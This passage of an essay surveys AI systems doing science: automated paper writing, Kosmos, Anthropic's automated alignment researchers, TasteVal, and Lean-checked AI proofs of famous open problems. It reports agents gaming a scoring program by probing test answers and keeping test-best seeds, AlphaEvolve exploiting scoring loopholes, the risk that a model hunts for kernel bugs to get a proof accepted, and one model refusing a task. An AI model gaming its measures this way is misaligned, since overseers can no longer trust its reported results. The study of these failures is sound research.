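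Some scientists object that a discoverer also needs standing in the scientific community, for example as someone who can give reasons for a claim and defend it. Duede and Friedman accept that current AI systems usually lack this standing, though they expect it to become less of a barrier. They do not argue that AI should win prizes. The ART preprint makes the same distinction, crediting AI agents with the discovery in its title but listing six people as its only authors. This is sensible because, although Claude may have found the array, only people at Anthropic can open the training records to answer Mestre, or correct the preprint if it is wrong.

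## Research carried out entirely in software

Anthropic's scientists had to do laboratory experiments to confirm that the array Claude had noticed produces RNA. Machine learning research rarely requires a laboratory, since a typical experiment consists of training a model and measuring its performance. An agent with a computer can run such an experiment from start to finish. If people still have to step in, the reason can't be faulty laboratory equipment or missing supplies.

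### From a workshop theme to a finished paper

Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, worked with university researchers to build The AI Scientist, which writes whole machine-learning papers. In a *Nature* article, Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*, describe how it uses existing language models in four phases:

1. **Ideas.** A person names an area of machine learning. The system builds up a list of ideas, each with a rationale and a plan, then searches the literature and drops any idea too close to published work.
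2. **Experiments.** It writes and runs code in four stages. It gets a basic version working, tunes the settings, carries out the plan, and then removes parts one at a time to see which of them matter. It tries many variants at each stage and starts the next stage from the best one.
3. **Writing.** It fills in a blank conference template from its notes and plots, and looks for papers to cite over 20 rounds of searching.
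4. **Review.** A program called the Automated Reviewer, also based on a language model, writes five reviews and then decides whether to accept the paper.

The last phase gives the system a verifier of its own. To test it, the team ran the Automated Reviewer on papers with known conference decisions. For human reviewers, they used a 2021 experiment that measured how far reviewers agreed with one another. The main score averaged two figures: the share of accepted papers that a reviewer would also accept, and the share of rejected papers that it would also reject. On papers from 2025, which the model could not have seen in training, the Automated Reviewer scored 66 per cent, the same as people. But the two make opposite mistakes:

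| | Rejects a paper the conference accepted | Accepts a paper the conference rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers | 52% | 17% |
| Automated Reviewer, 2025 papers | 17% | 52% |

If a system wrote 100 papers and ten deserved acceptance, reviewers with the human error rates would accept about five good papers and 15 bad ones. The Automated Reviewer would accept eight good papers and 47 bad ones, so someone else would still have to do most of the sorting.

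The AI Scientist's papers get higher scores from the Automated Reviewer when the system uses newer models or more computing time. An improvement in quality is plausible, but the evidence has the same weakness as Co-Scientist's tournament, since the scores show only how a language model rates the papers.

### Who picked the three papers

For an outside test, the team submitted three papers by The AI Scientist to a workshop at ICLR 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. The team had prompted the system with the workshop's theme, which was the limits of deep learning, including ideas that had failed to improve it. One paper received scores of 6, 7 and 6, where 6 means "weak accept" and 7 means "accept". The organisers said they would very likely have accepted it, but the team withdrew it, as agreed beforehand, because the research community had not yet set standards for publishing AI-generated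 papers. The other two papers did not meet the standard for acceptance.

The workshop accepted about 70 per cent of submissions, so three papers of ordinary quality would have had two acceptances on average and a 97 per cent chance of at least one. In early 2025 the AI Scientist could write a passable workshop paper but did not do as well as a typical entrant. The team's researchers agreed with the reviewers about the best paper and thought none of the three was good enough for the main conference, which accepted 32 per cent of submissions.

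The reviewers were not told which of the 43 submissions came from AI, but accounts differ on whether they knew that any did. According to the *Nature* article, they knew that some did, while an earlier preprint, *The AI Scientist-v2* (2025), states that they learned of the experiment only after they had finished reviewing.

People did not edit the papers or the code, but they picked out the most promising outputs at each stage and chose the three submissions. Yamada and colleagues correctly reply that the system would have produced the same three papers without this selection, along with others, at a higher total cost. This is a good reason to call the system the papers' author. But the team selected partly for code that ran and correctly implemented the idea, and incorrect code is one of the system's common faults. Without that filtering, the workshop would have received more papers, some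 of them wrong, and the Automated Reviewer's lenient ratings would have been the only way to tell which.

Checking the code was especially important because the successful paper reported a negative result. If an idea fails to improve a model, the idea may be bad or the program may contain a bug, and the final numbers can look the same either way.

The other common faults are naive or underdeveloped ideas, experiments that aren't rigorous enough, duplicated figures, and inaccurate citations. A careful reader can spot a duplicated figure in a minute, but checking whether a program does what the paper claims takes much longer, and workshop reviewers rarely try.

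### How Kosmos keeps track of a long run

The AI Scientist generates its own data, whereas Kosmos analyses data that scientists have already collected. Several of Robin's developers built Kosmos at the company Edison Scientific. *Kosmos* (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, 2025) addresses a limitation of earlier agents, which tended to lose coherence after a certain number of steps.

A scientist gives Kosmos a dataset and a research objective, and it works in cycles for up to 12 hours. In each cycle it starts up to ten tasks, assigning some to agents that analyse the data and others to agents that read papers. Summaries of their results go into a shared record, which the team calls a world model. Kosmos uses this record to choose the next tasks, so a finding from the data can lead to a literature search, and a paper can lead to a new analysis. In an average run, the agents perform 166 analyses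 and read 1,500 papers. At the end, Kosmos writes three or four reports and links each statement to a paper or to the code behind it.

One run compared two groups of brain cells in ageing mice, one of which is especially vulnerable to the early changes of Alzheimer's disease. The data agents found that a gene called *Atp10a* was more active in the vulnerable cells, and the literature agents found that it encodes a flippase, an enzyme that moves fats from one side of a cell's membrane to the other. The gene's activity fell with age. Kosmos checked whether other flippases made up for the loss and found that nine of them had also declined. It proposed that without these enzymes a particular fat ends up on the outside of the cell, where it signals the brain's immune cells to eat the neuron.

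The scientists who had collected the data had not thought of this explanation. They looked for the same pattern in another group's mouse data and found it, though the changes were smaller. All of this evidence is about gene activity, so showing that immune cells remove the neurons for this reason would take laboratory experiments.

Another run used unpublished measurements from the brains of cooled mice, so that Kosmos could not copy a published conclusion. Kosmos identified the same main chemical change as the team that had taken the measurements. This is good evidence that it can analyse data competently, although the people who supplied the data also supplied a question they knew the data could answer.

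### How accurate the reports were

Mitchener and colleagues took 102 statements from three reports and asked scientists to check each one, without showing them the code or paper that Kosmos had cited. The percentages they give correspond to these counts:

| Basis of the statement | Supported | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 47 of 55 | 85.5% |
| Published literature | 23 of 28 | 82.1% |
| Synthesis of the two | 11 of 19 | 57.9% |
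| All | 81 of 102 | 79.4% |

The third row covers only 19 statements, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 36 and 77 per cent. Errors do most harm in the synthesis, because it contains the new idea. In one of the reports on heart disease, for example, Kosmos correctly found that people whose genes give them more of a protein called SOD2 tend to have less scarring of the heart. It then proposed that a genetic variant acts by disrupting a site where a small RNA molecule attaches. The RNA does attach somewhere in that stretch of the gene, but current databases predict no site where the variant lies.

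Each finding in a report rests on about 25 claims, so if 79.4 per cent of claims are right, about five of the 25 will be wrong. Readers can find the errors by following the links to code and papers, but Mitchener and colleagues accept that this takes experts in the field a lot of time. They also found that Kosmos overstated its claims and tended to treat statistically significant results as scientifically valuable.

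This affects the claim that one run does months of work. Mitchener and colleagues calculated 4.1 months by allowing 15 minutes for each paper and two hours for each analysis:

$$\frac{1{,}500\times 0.25+166\times 2}{174}\approx 4.1 \text{ months of 174 hours}$$

More than half of that time is for reading 1,500 papers in full, which few scientists would do to answer one question. The research groups that worked with Kosmos gave a higher estimate. They estimated that its findings would have taken them about six months on average. Neither figure subtracts the time needed to check the reports.

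### The column that Kosmos ignored

A molecular geneticist at Stanford University gave Kosmos a dataset with 30 million rows, according to 张 (2026), in *AI参与科研方式发生深刻变化*, an article in China's *Science and Technology Daily*. Kosmos at first ignored a column that distinguished two kinds of DNA region. After the scientist corrected it, Kosmos found a feature of cancer cells that nobody had noticed.

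Kosmos found the result only after the correction, which suggests that the scientist was needed. But this is a single case, and Kosmos gives different results from run to run, so it might have used the column without help on a second attempt. Running it several times with the original brief would have shown whether it needed the correction.

The scientist contributed by knowing what the column meant and that it was important. A sentence in the brief might have supplied the same information. Mitchener and colleagues found that Kosmos worked best when people had clearly labelled, formatted and normalised the data, and that in early runs its focus and results changed with how they had prepared it. People therefore do some of the interpretation before Kosmos starts, when they prepare the data.

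### Nine agents and one number

Checking Kosmos's conclusions is slow because each needs its own test. In April 2026, Anthropic described an experiment on a problem where a computer could score every attempt. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave the problem to nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6. They call these copies automated alignment researchers. Alignment research is work on making AI systems behave as people intend.

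The problem was about supervision. People may one day have to train AI systems that are more capable than they are, and researchers can study a small version of this by having a weak model teach a stronger one. The weak teacher labels a set of examples, some of them wrongly, and the strong student has to learn from these labels without simply copying the mistakes. The measure of success is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

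$$\text{PGR}=\frac{S-W}{C-W}$$

Here $W$ is the weak teacher's score, $C$ is the student's score after training on correct labels, and $S$ is its score after training with only the teacher's help. Suppose the teacher is right 60 per cent of the time and the student would reach 80 per cent with correct labels. A method that brings the student to 64.6 per cent then has a PGR of 4.6/20, or 0.23, and one that brings it to 79.4 per cent has a PGR of 19.4/20, or 0.97.

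Those were the PGRs that the people and the agents achieved on the main task, which was to predict which of two chatbot answers people prefer:

| | Two Anthropic researchers | Nine agents |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 7 days | 5 days, or 800 agent-hours in total |
| Methods | Tuned four published methods | Devised their own, with the researchers' code to start from |
| Best PGR | 0.23 | 0.97 |

The agents' work cost about $18,000. Anthropic describes the four published methods as some of the most promising from earlier research, so the baseline was serious. But the comparison favored the agents, which had 800 hours and were free to invent new methods, while the researchers had less time and were improving known ones.

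### What the agents did to the score

People chose the problem, the two models, the data and the PGR measure, and gave each agent a different, deliberately vague direction to explore. Nine agents that started without these directions soon converged on a few approaches, such as training the student on its own predictions, and ended with a lower PGR.

More detailed guidance made the agents do worse. Agents required to plan, code and test in a fixed order did less well than agents with no set procedure, which tended to try a small experiment first and commit to full training only if it worked. Giving agents lists of specific ideas that Claude had written in advance also hurt their results. Both findings come from development runs, not a full experiment. The useful human contribution was therefore to spread the agents out, and the agents handled the rest of the search better alone.

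They also exploited the measure. Each agent could submit predictions to a scoring program as often as it liked, and the team found several ways in which agents raised the score without solving the problem:

- Some trained the same model from many random starting points, kept whichever scored best on the test, and built the next version from it.
- Some changed the answer to one test question and left all the others alone. If the score rose, the new answer was correct. They used this on the questions they were least sure of.
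- On a mathematics task, they noticed that the most common answer to a problem was often the right one, and so had no need of the teacher.
- On a coding task, they ran the programs they were supposed to judge.

None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and the agents found new ones after the team patched the set-up. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was very strict, such as ten in hundreds of hours of work. People had to recognise that these high scores did not count, because the agents were succeeding by the measure itself.

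The agents could keep submitting until their test score went up, so some of the 0.97 may reflect tuning to that test. New data provide a better check. Wen and colleagues applied two of the agents' methods from the chat task to mathematics and coding, changing only the settings. The best method worked on both. The other, which relied on the student's own first guesses, worked on mathematics but failed on coding, where those guesses were much poorer.

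The team then tried another of the top methods, with a PGR of 0.78, on a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. The score improved by half a point, which could easily be chance. Wen and colleagues suspect that they had not found the best way to draw out the larger model's judgements. They may be right, but the method still needs to work outside the small models the agents developed it for. In a follow-up, Anthropic had Claude train models to do better on public benchmarks of failures such as deception, so the agents again had a ready-made score to improve.

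### A test of who chooses experiments best

The agents may have succeeded because they chose better experiments than the two researchers, or simply because they wrote code faster and tried more things. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) designed *TasteVal* to separate these explanations. They define research taste as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results. TasteVal sets the problem in advance and measures experiment design and interpretation.

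The participant, a person or a model, acts as the researcher and describes experiments only in words. A separate agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it and reports back, without knowing whether a person or a model is giving the instructions. Each attempt is allowed 40 hours of computing on one graphics processor. The eight tasks come from AI research, such as choosing training data or making a model resist hostile prompts. Jaffe and Sherburn keep the details secret so that models can't learn the answers in training, but they published one unused task.

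In that example, the researcher must select 500 million tokens from a pool of about five billion to train a small language model in nine languages, which count equally towards the score. The pool holds 1.47 billion tokens of Chinese and only 12 million of Zulu. An equal share would be about 55.5 million tokens per language, so the Zulu text would have to appear between four and five times. It might be better to repeat it less and give the space to other languages, or to spend the effort on removing cookie notices and spam. Every experiment uses up part of the 40 hours, so the researcher will get further by choosing informative ones.

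The measure is a ratio of computing time:

$$\text{compute multiplier}=\frac{\text{hours the expert needed}}{\text{hours the model needed}}$$

The multiplier is the expert's time divided by the model's time to reach the same score, which is the lower of their two final scores. If the expert took the full 40 hours to reach their best score and the model matched it after 20, the multiplier is 40/20, or 2. If the model took the full 40 hours to reach a lower final score, which the expert had passed after 10, the multiplier is 10/40, or 0.25.

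Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. They paid each expert to read about the field for 4 to 16 hours first. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the standard for the models. Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, averaged over tasks and over six runs per task, which means it needed less than half the computing time of the best expert attempt to reach the same score. A run cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert's attempt, which was mostly salary.

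The 95 per cent confidence interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, because there were only eight tasks and the results differed greatly between them. The lead could therefore be small, but comparing a model's average run with the best of two or more experts is a demanding standard. Opus 5.5 also refused to do one task, though leaving that task out for everyone hardly changes the result. The best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, while their final scores, regardless of computing time, have doubled about every 15 months.

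### Why this weakens the case for human choice

In most of the earlier cases, people helped choose what to test, but nobody tried the same work without them. TasteVal comes much closer to testing directly whether people are needed. It keeps the brief, the equipment and the coding agent the same, and varies only whether an expert or a model chooses the experiments. On these tasks, a model reached the experts' scores sooner than the experts did.

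Faster coding is unlikely to explain this, because the same agent did the coding for everybody. Cheating is also unlikely to explain it. The researcher in TasteVal never sees the test score, so it could not tune its work to the test as some of the alignment agents did. Other kinds of cheating were possible, but an AI auditor with access to the full records found none in the official submissions of the leading models.

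Jaffe and Sherburn had a language model classify 540 of the models' official submissions, and none contained a component that was new to the literature. None of the experts' submissions did either; 20 per cent of them followed an existing recipe, 72 per cent combined existing parts, and 8 per cent changed at least one part. The tasks may not call for invention, in which case TasteVal can't show whether models or experts would be better at it.

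The experts were better at judging whether a result was real. The strongest began by repeating an experiment to see how much the score varied by chance, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1, another leading model, rarely repeated an experiment with a different random starting point. Opus 5.5's overall lead suggests that such a weakness need not be decisive when scoring is quick and accurate. It could do far more harm where measurements are noisy, as with the yeast growth that Adam measured.

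TasteVal also leaves several choices untested. Each task came with a clear measure of success, whereas researchers often have to invent one. Jaffe and Sherburn hid the measure for four tasks and tested two older models on them. The multiplier of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and that of Opus 4.5 from 0.14 to 0.057. With so few tasks, both drops could be due to chance. The experts had also been able to see the measure, so the lower figures do not show that people would have done better than the models without it.

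The experts were not allowed to use AI to design experiments or interpret results, so the test can't show whether a person working with Opus 5.5 would beat Opus 5.5 alone. Jaffe and Sherburn had already decided that the tasks were worth doing, so neither the experts nor the model had to make that judgment.

### Choosing what to work on

The evidence on that decision is thinner, partly because it is hard to say what a right answer would be. Anthropic built a test called TASTE from 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research, each labelled with the one that experienced researchers preferred. It estimates that human researchers agree with these labels only 77 per cent of the time. The labels also reflect researchers' preferences, so a model that disagreed with them might sometimes be right.

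*Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (Chen, 2026) found that strong language models produce reasonable ideas, but from a narrower range than people do and with a different emphasis. The alignment agents similarly concentrated on a few approaches, and a person only had to give them nine vague directions to fix this.

Wen and colleagues question whether research needs taste at all. If taste just means picking directions that turn out well, trying many different ones may work as well. Their experience supports this, because the agents succeeded in many directions that the researchers had expected to fail and would have ruled out.

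The argument works best when an attempt costs little and a computer can score it, as with agents at $22 an hour, and is much weaker for drug trials. It also depends on somebody having already chosen what to measure. The agents could find out which methods raised the PGR, but more attempts would not have shown whether teaching a strong model with a weak one was the right problem to study.

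## Mathematics: AI proofs and the people around them

The agents in Anthropic's alignment experiment raised their scores partly by exploiting the scoring program. Mathematics has a verifier that is much harder to exploit, the proof checker. Readers can know that a checked proof is valid without trusting its author or even understanding the proof. In the autumn of 2026, AI systems produced checked proofs of several of the most famous open problems in mathematics. People contributed much more to some of these proofs than to others.

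### How Lean checks a small theorem

The checker behind most of these results is Lean, a programming language for writing definitions, statements and proofs. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, prefers it to similar languages mainly because of its library, Mathlib, a large collection of mathematics that has already passed the checker. Here is a Lean proof that the sum of two even numbers is even:

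```
def IsEven (n : Nat) : Prop := ∃ k, n = 2 * k

theorem even_add_even (m n : Nat) (hm : IsEven m) (hn : IsEven n) :
    IsEven (m + n) := by
  obtain ⟨a, ha⟩ := hm
  obtain ⟨b, hb⟩ := hn
  exact ⟨a + b, by omega⟩
```

The first line defines a number $n$ as even if some whole number $k$ satisfies $n = 2k$. The next two lines state the theorem, and the last three prove it. The proof takes numbers $a$ and $b$ with $m = 2a$ and $n = 2b$, and uses $a+b$ as the number whose double is $m+n$. The word `omega` calls a program that does the arithmetic.

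Lean expands this text into elementary steps, and a small program called the kernel tests each one. The kernel checks whatever `omega` produces, so it doesn't matter how `omega` found its answer. The same is true if an AI model writes the whole proof.

Lean lets authors write `sorry` where a proof is missing, and the American Institute of Mathematics publishes open problems with `sorry` in place of the proof. Anyone can have Lean list the axioms (unproved assumptions) a theorem depends on, and a `sorry` appears in that list as an extra axiom.

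### What the checker leaves to people

The kernel cannot check whether a formal statement means what its author intended. Suppose someone defining "even" types `2 + k` instead of `2 * k`. "Even" now means "at least 2". The proof above stops working, but changing `a + b` to `a + b + 2` repairs it, and Lean then accepts a theorem named `even_add_even` that is not about even numbers.

Some mistakes in formal statements become apparent because the statements can't be proved. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the blog of Kevin Buzzard's project to teach mathematicians Lean, gives a faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem. It says that $a^n+b^n$ never equals $c^n$ for natural numbers $a$, $b$, $c$ and $n$, with $n$ at least 3. Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and $0^3+0^3=0^3$, so the statement is false. Lean accepts it as a statement, but no proof of it will compile.

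An expert can spot that error in seconds. Other statements depend on definitions that Mathlib does not yet contain. A proposed formal version of the Hodge conjecture, another famous open problem, needs over 10,000 lines of new code just to state the conjecture. The company Axiom has a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the building blocks of all finite symmetries. About 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions determine what Axiom's theorem says, and Xena's writer reports having met no human who claims to have checked the most intricate ones carefully. According to the same post, the best evidence that these definitions are right is that Axiom's code proves the theorem. That is reasonable evidence, since a wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false, as with Fermat, but it would not catch a mistake like `2 + k`.

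The kernel is also software and can have bugs. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that AI agents are very effective at finding them, and Lean's developers had to deal with kernel flaws twice in August 2026. A model whose only goal is to have its proof accepted could look for such a flaw instead of a proof. Lean's developers responded by supplying several independently written kernels, so that a false proof would have to get past all of them. Claude wrote one of these, con-leche, under close human supervision, along with a proof that the kernel is consistent if ordinary set theory is.

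### FunSearch and AlphaEvolve

Before language models could write long proofs, they contributed to mathematics by proposing objects that a program could score. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes et al., 2023) describes one such system, Google DeepMind's FunSearch. People wrote a program with one function missing and a second program to score the results. A language model proposed versions of the missing function, the computer ran and scored them, and the best ones went back to the model as examples to improve on.

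One problem FunSearch worked on was finding large cap sets, which are sets of points in a grid with no three on a line. The grid has three positions in each dimension, and lines that leave one edge re-enter at the opposite one. In two dimensions, the largest cap set has four of the nine points. In eight dimensions, the grid has 6,561 points, and the largest known cap set had 496 until FunSearch found one with 512. That set was hard to find, but a computer can easily check it by going through its 130,816 pairs of points, because any two points determine the third point on their line.

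AlphaEvolve, DeepMind's 2025 successor, could rewrite whole programs. It found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the method known since 1969 needs. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano, Tao and colleagues tried it on 67 problems and found that it would exploit loopholes left in the scoring code.

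People had to supply a way to score answers to each problem, so the method worked only where a better answer was an object with a higher score. Finding a set of 512 points proves that a set of that size exists, but scoring could not prove that a set of 513 is impossible, or that a statement holds for infinitely many numbers. Those claims need a proof, and by 2026 a model could write one in Lean and use the proof checker's result in place of a score.

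### The Riemann hypothesis

In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that the non-trivial zeros of the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, all lie on a single line in the complex plane. As Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*, explains, this gives the best possible control over how far the count of primes can stray from its expected value. Write $\pi(x)$ for the number of primes up to $x$ and $\mathrm{li}(x)=\int_0^x dt/\ln t$ for the expected number. Lowell Schoenfeld showed in 1976 that if Riemann was right, then for every $x$ from 2,657 upwards

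$$|\pi(x)-\mathrm{li}(x)|<\frac{\sqrt{x}\,\ln x}{8\pi}$$

There are 78,498 primes below one million, and the expected number is about 78,628. The difference is 130, and the formula allows almost 550.

Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis with Claude and released it on 20 November 2026. The proof also covers the generalized hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, which are used to study how primes are distributed in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15, ...

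By Alpöge's account, he chose the approach and Claude did much of the work of carrying it out. The proof builds on an argument that Sergei Stepanov used on a simpler analogue of the problem. Stepanov's method needs functions that vanish several times over at the same point, and whole numbers have no obvious equivalent. Alpöge saw two ideas working together in a toy version of the problem and directed the work towards a setting where the same combination might supply that equivalent. Claude then worked out how to repeat the trick often enough, using a branch of number theory that Alpöge does not know well. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Alpöge as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

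The evidence for this division of labour is Alpöge's memory and a timeline that Claude compiled afterwards. The account is believable, partly because Alpöge admits to not yet understanding parts of the proof. It doesn't establish whether Claude needed the guidance, and nobody has reported giving the same model the problem without help from a number theorist who had been thinking about it since childhood.

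### Seventeen million lines and how people checked them

Alpöge published no paper. Claude had generated a text of more than 250,000 pages, which Alpöge considered unreadable, so the proof came out only as about 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files. No person could check that by reading, yet it took one day to certify. In the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Lean's users set out four conditions and how the proof met them:

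1. **The statement is right.** It was already in Mathlib, where experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it.
2. **The code compiles.** Dozens of people compiled it and got the same result.
3. **The code proves that statement.** Two independent tools compared Alpöge's theorem with Mathlib's and found them identical.
4. **The proof is valid.** Several kernels, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted it.

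The first condition was unusually easy to meet. Loeffler and Stoll's *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes how people had stated the hypothesis in Lean well before anyone had a proof, so neither Alpöge nor Claude could have adjusted the statement to fit the argument. The earlier work also handled small details in the wording that are easy to get wrong. For instance, the zeta function has no value at 1, but functions in Lean must have a value everywhere, so Mathlib's statement excludes that point.

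Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, used Claude Code to run a separate check of the proof. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that every file compiled, that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, and that a second kernel accepted all 1,484,729 declarations on which they rest. A kernel returns the same result whoever runs it, so the check is not circular even though Claude also helped write the proof. The scripts are public, and others who repeated the work, including Andrew Sutherland at MIT, reached the same conclusion.

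On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to rewrite the 17-million-line proof in about 76,000 lines, less than half a per cent of its original length. A more readable edition has 300,000 lines. Rubinstein also checked the 76,000-line version, and all six kernels accepted it. Most of the original lines were therefore unnecessary, and AI removed them in only five days with help from a few people.

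### Navier–Stokes and the meaning of blowup

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow:

$$\frac{\partial u}{\partial t}+(u\cdot\nabla)u=\nu\,\Delta u-\nabla p+f,\qquad \nabla\cdot u=0$$

Here $u$ is the velocity at each point, $p$ the pressure, $\nu$ the viscosity (the fluid's internal friction) and $f$ any outside force. Without viscosity, the equations become the Euler equations. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for settling whether a smooth flow in three dimensions always stays smooth or can blow up, meaning that the velocity somewhere becomes infinite in a finite time.

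A much simpler equation, $du/dt=u^2-u$, shows the competition involved. The squared term makes $u$ grow faster as it gets larger, as the term $(u\cdot\nabla)u$ can in a fluid, and $-u$ damps it, as viscosity does. If $u$ starts at 0.5, the damping is stronger and $u$ fades to zero. If it starts at 2, it reaches infinity when $t$ is about 0.69. In a real flow, the balance between the two effects differs at every point and every scale, which is why the problem stayed open.

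On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a Navier–Stokes blowup with a smooth outside force, which the official wording of the prize problem allows. Smithsonian Magazine describes it as a vortex that spirals inward and stretches like spaghetti. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026), OpenAI's mathematicians directed about 10,000 agents running on an unreleased model. The agents reached the result about 88 hours after the first one started, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra spent another 17 hours putting it into Lean. The agents used roughly 130 billion tokens on this problem and 300 billion on all the problems OpenAI tried. In *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, Willison (2026) calculates that 300 billion tokens would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public price, though OpenAI's own costs are unknown.

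Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had been working with Alpöge on similar questions for almost a year. They released their own proofs the same day, for the Euler equations and some related equations, also with a smooth force. Tao (2026), in *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term for the incompressible porous medium*, credits the approach to earlier work by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. The method builds a flow in layers, each a small, rapidly varying correction to the one before. The existing flow amplifies each new layer until that layer dominates, in time for the next one. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had made the method work only with a rougher outside force.

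In November, Buckmaster and Alpöge removed the outside force, with heavy use of AI. They used a strategy that specialists had expected might work. A computer builds an approximate flow that keeps repeating itself in smaller and faster copies, and a proof then shows that an exact solution lies nearby. (Similarly, one can prove that 2 has a square root close to 1.4142 by checking that 1.4142² is slightly less than 2 and 1.4143² is slightly more.) With Matei Coiculescu, they also proved blowup for the unforced Euler equations.

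### Who deserves credit for September

Buckmaster and Alpöge had made their breakthrough on 15 August. Buckmaster says that OpenAI sent its first prompt only after hearing rumours of it. The pair had used OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, throughout and had put all their drafts into it. Buckmaster asked OpenAI whether its model had trained on those sessions and reports getting no answer. Scientific American reports a further allegation that a single prompt was enough to finish the work.

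OpenAI agrees that a rumour started its effort. It says it heard on 1 September that two of the Clay problems had been solved, and set its model to work on all the open ones. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes follow-up prompts to the group of agents that succeeded. The company says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before publication, and that the proofs differ significantly. After finishing, it offered a joint announcement recognising the pair's priority. According to Willison, it also offered to let Buckmaster write the paper on OpenAI's result, but would not accept Alpöge as a co-author because Alpöge works for a competitor.

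OpenAI first said it was unlikely that de-identified data from the pair's sessions had helped to improve its models, but that it could not rule this out. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) and KDnuggets' *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics' Biggest Problems?* (2026) carry a firmer denial that Buckmaster's prompts in the preceding two months could have influenced the model. That period includes the August breakthrough but not most of the year in which the pair were developing their ideas.

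Similar methods would not prove a leak, because both teams could read Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's work. Copenhagen's claim to the ART system ran into the same difficulty. But the rumour was useful even if no data leaked. A rival who knows that somebody has just solved a problem with current AI knows that the problem is within reach, which is the hardest thing to know before spending millions of dollars. Willison compares this to computer security, where a rumour of a bug can now be enough for agents to find it. On OpenAI's own account, then, Buckmaster and Alpöge contributed to its proof by giving the company a reason to look for one.

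### The 722 manuscripts

OpenAI's next release, on 6 October, involved far less human attention to each result. Mowshowitz reports in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that the company gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. It then posted 722 manuscripts containing solutions to, or progress on, 372 of the problems, about 9 per cent. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026).

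About 45 per cent of the papers came with Lean code, and none of the three withdrawn papers did. This is as expected if the checker works, because a proof with a sign error would not compile. Only three of the roughly 400 papers without Lean code were withdrawn, but that figure excludes any errors not found within a day.

Lean code published with a paper doesn't always prove the paper's theorem. Xena counts 290 theorems with code, and for about 38 of them the code doesn't even state the main result. One manuscript claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary later in the paper. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, and Xena suspects that OpenAI published before some of the formal proofs were finished. By mid-November, nobody had systematically put the remaining papers through the tests that the Riemann proof later passed, though Xena saw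 no reason to expect the papers to fail.

In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) call the mathematics in the collection astonishing and important, but they find most of the write-ups impenetrable and say that many of the papers differ from their Lean versions in subtle or significant ways. A reader may have to work out what such a paper claims before checking whether it is true. OpenAI had automated the proofs of hundreds of results but left much of this work to volunteers.

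### Quantum Yang–Mills theory

Yang–Mills theory describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, which holds atomic nuclei together. Physicists calculate with it successfully, but their methods produce infinite quantities that they have to cancel, and nobody had shown that a well-defined mathematical object lies behind the calculations. On 26 October OpenAI released a computer-checked AI proof that such an object exists in four dimensions for the pure theory, without matter. *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (Dan Kagan-Kans, 2026) covers the result and its reception. Proving existence is half of another Clay problem. The other half, the mass gap, is to prove that the theory's lightest particle has a mass above zero, and it was still open in late November.

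People had more to judge here than with the Riemann hypothesis, where "every zero lies on this line" has one natural reading. The claim that "the theory exists" depends on a list of properties that a quantum theory ought to have, and a checker cannot verify that the list describes the theory physicists use.

A committee of five outside experts accepted the proof in November. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026), in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, also say that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work the proof relies on. This complaint is easier to assess than Buckmaster's because it does not depend on what was in the training data. It also affects how the achievement should be described, since without the references readers can't tell whether the machine completed a programme that other people had largely worked out or started with only the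 question.

### What people still did

The results differ most in how much of the argument came from people:

| Result | Human part in the argument | What was still missing in late November |
|---|---|---|
| Riemann hypothesis | Alpöge chose the approach and guided the early work | An explanation that mathematicians can follow |
| Navier–Stokes, with a force | OpenAI's staff launched and prompted the agents | A readable proof, and agreement about credit |
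| Navier–Stokes, without a force | Buckmaster and Alpöge worked with AI throughout | A properly written paper |
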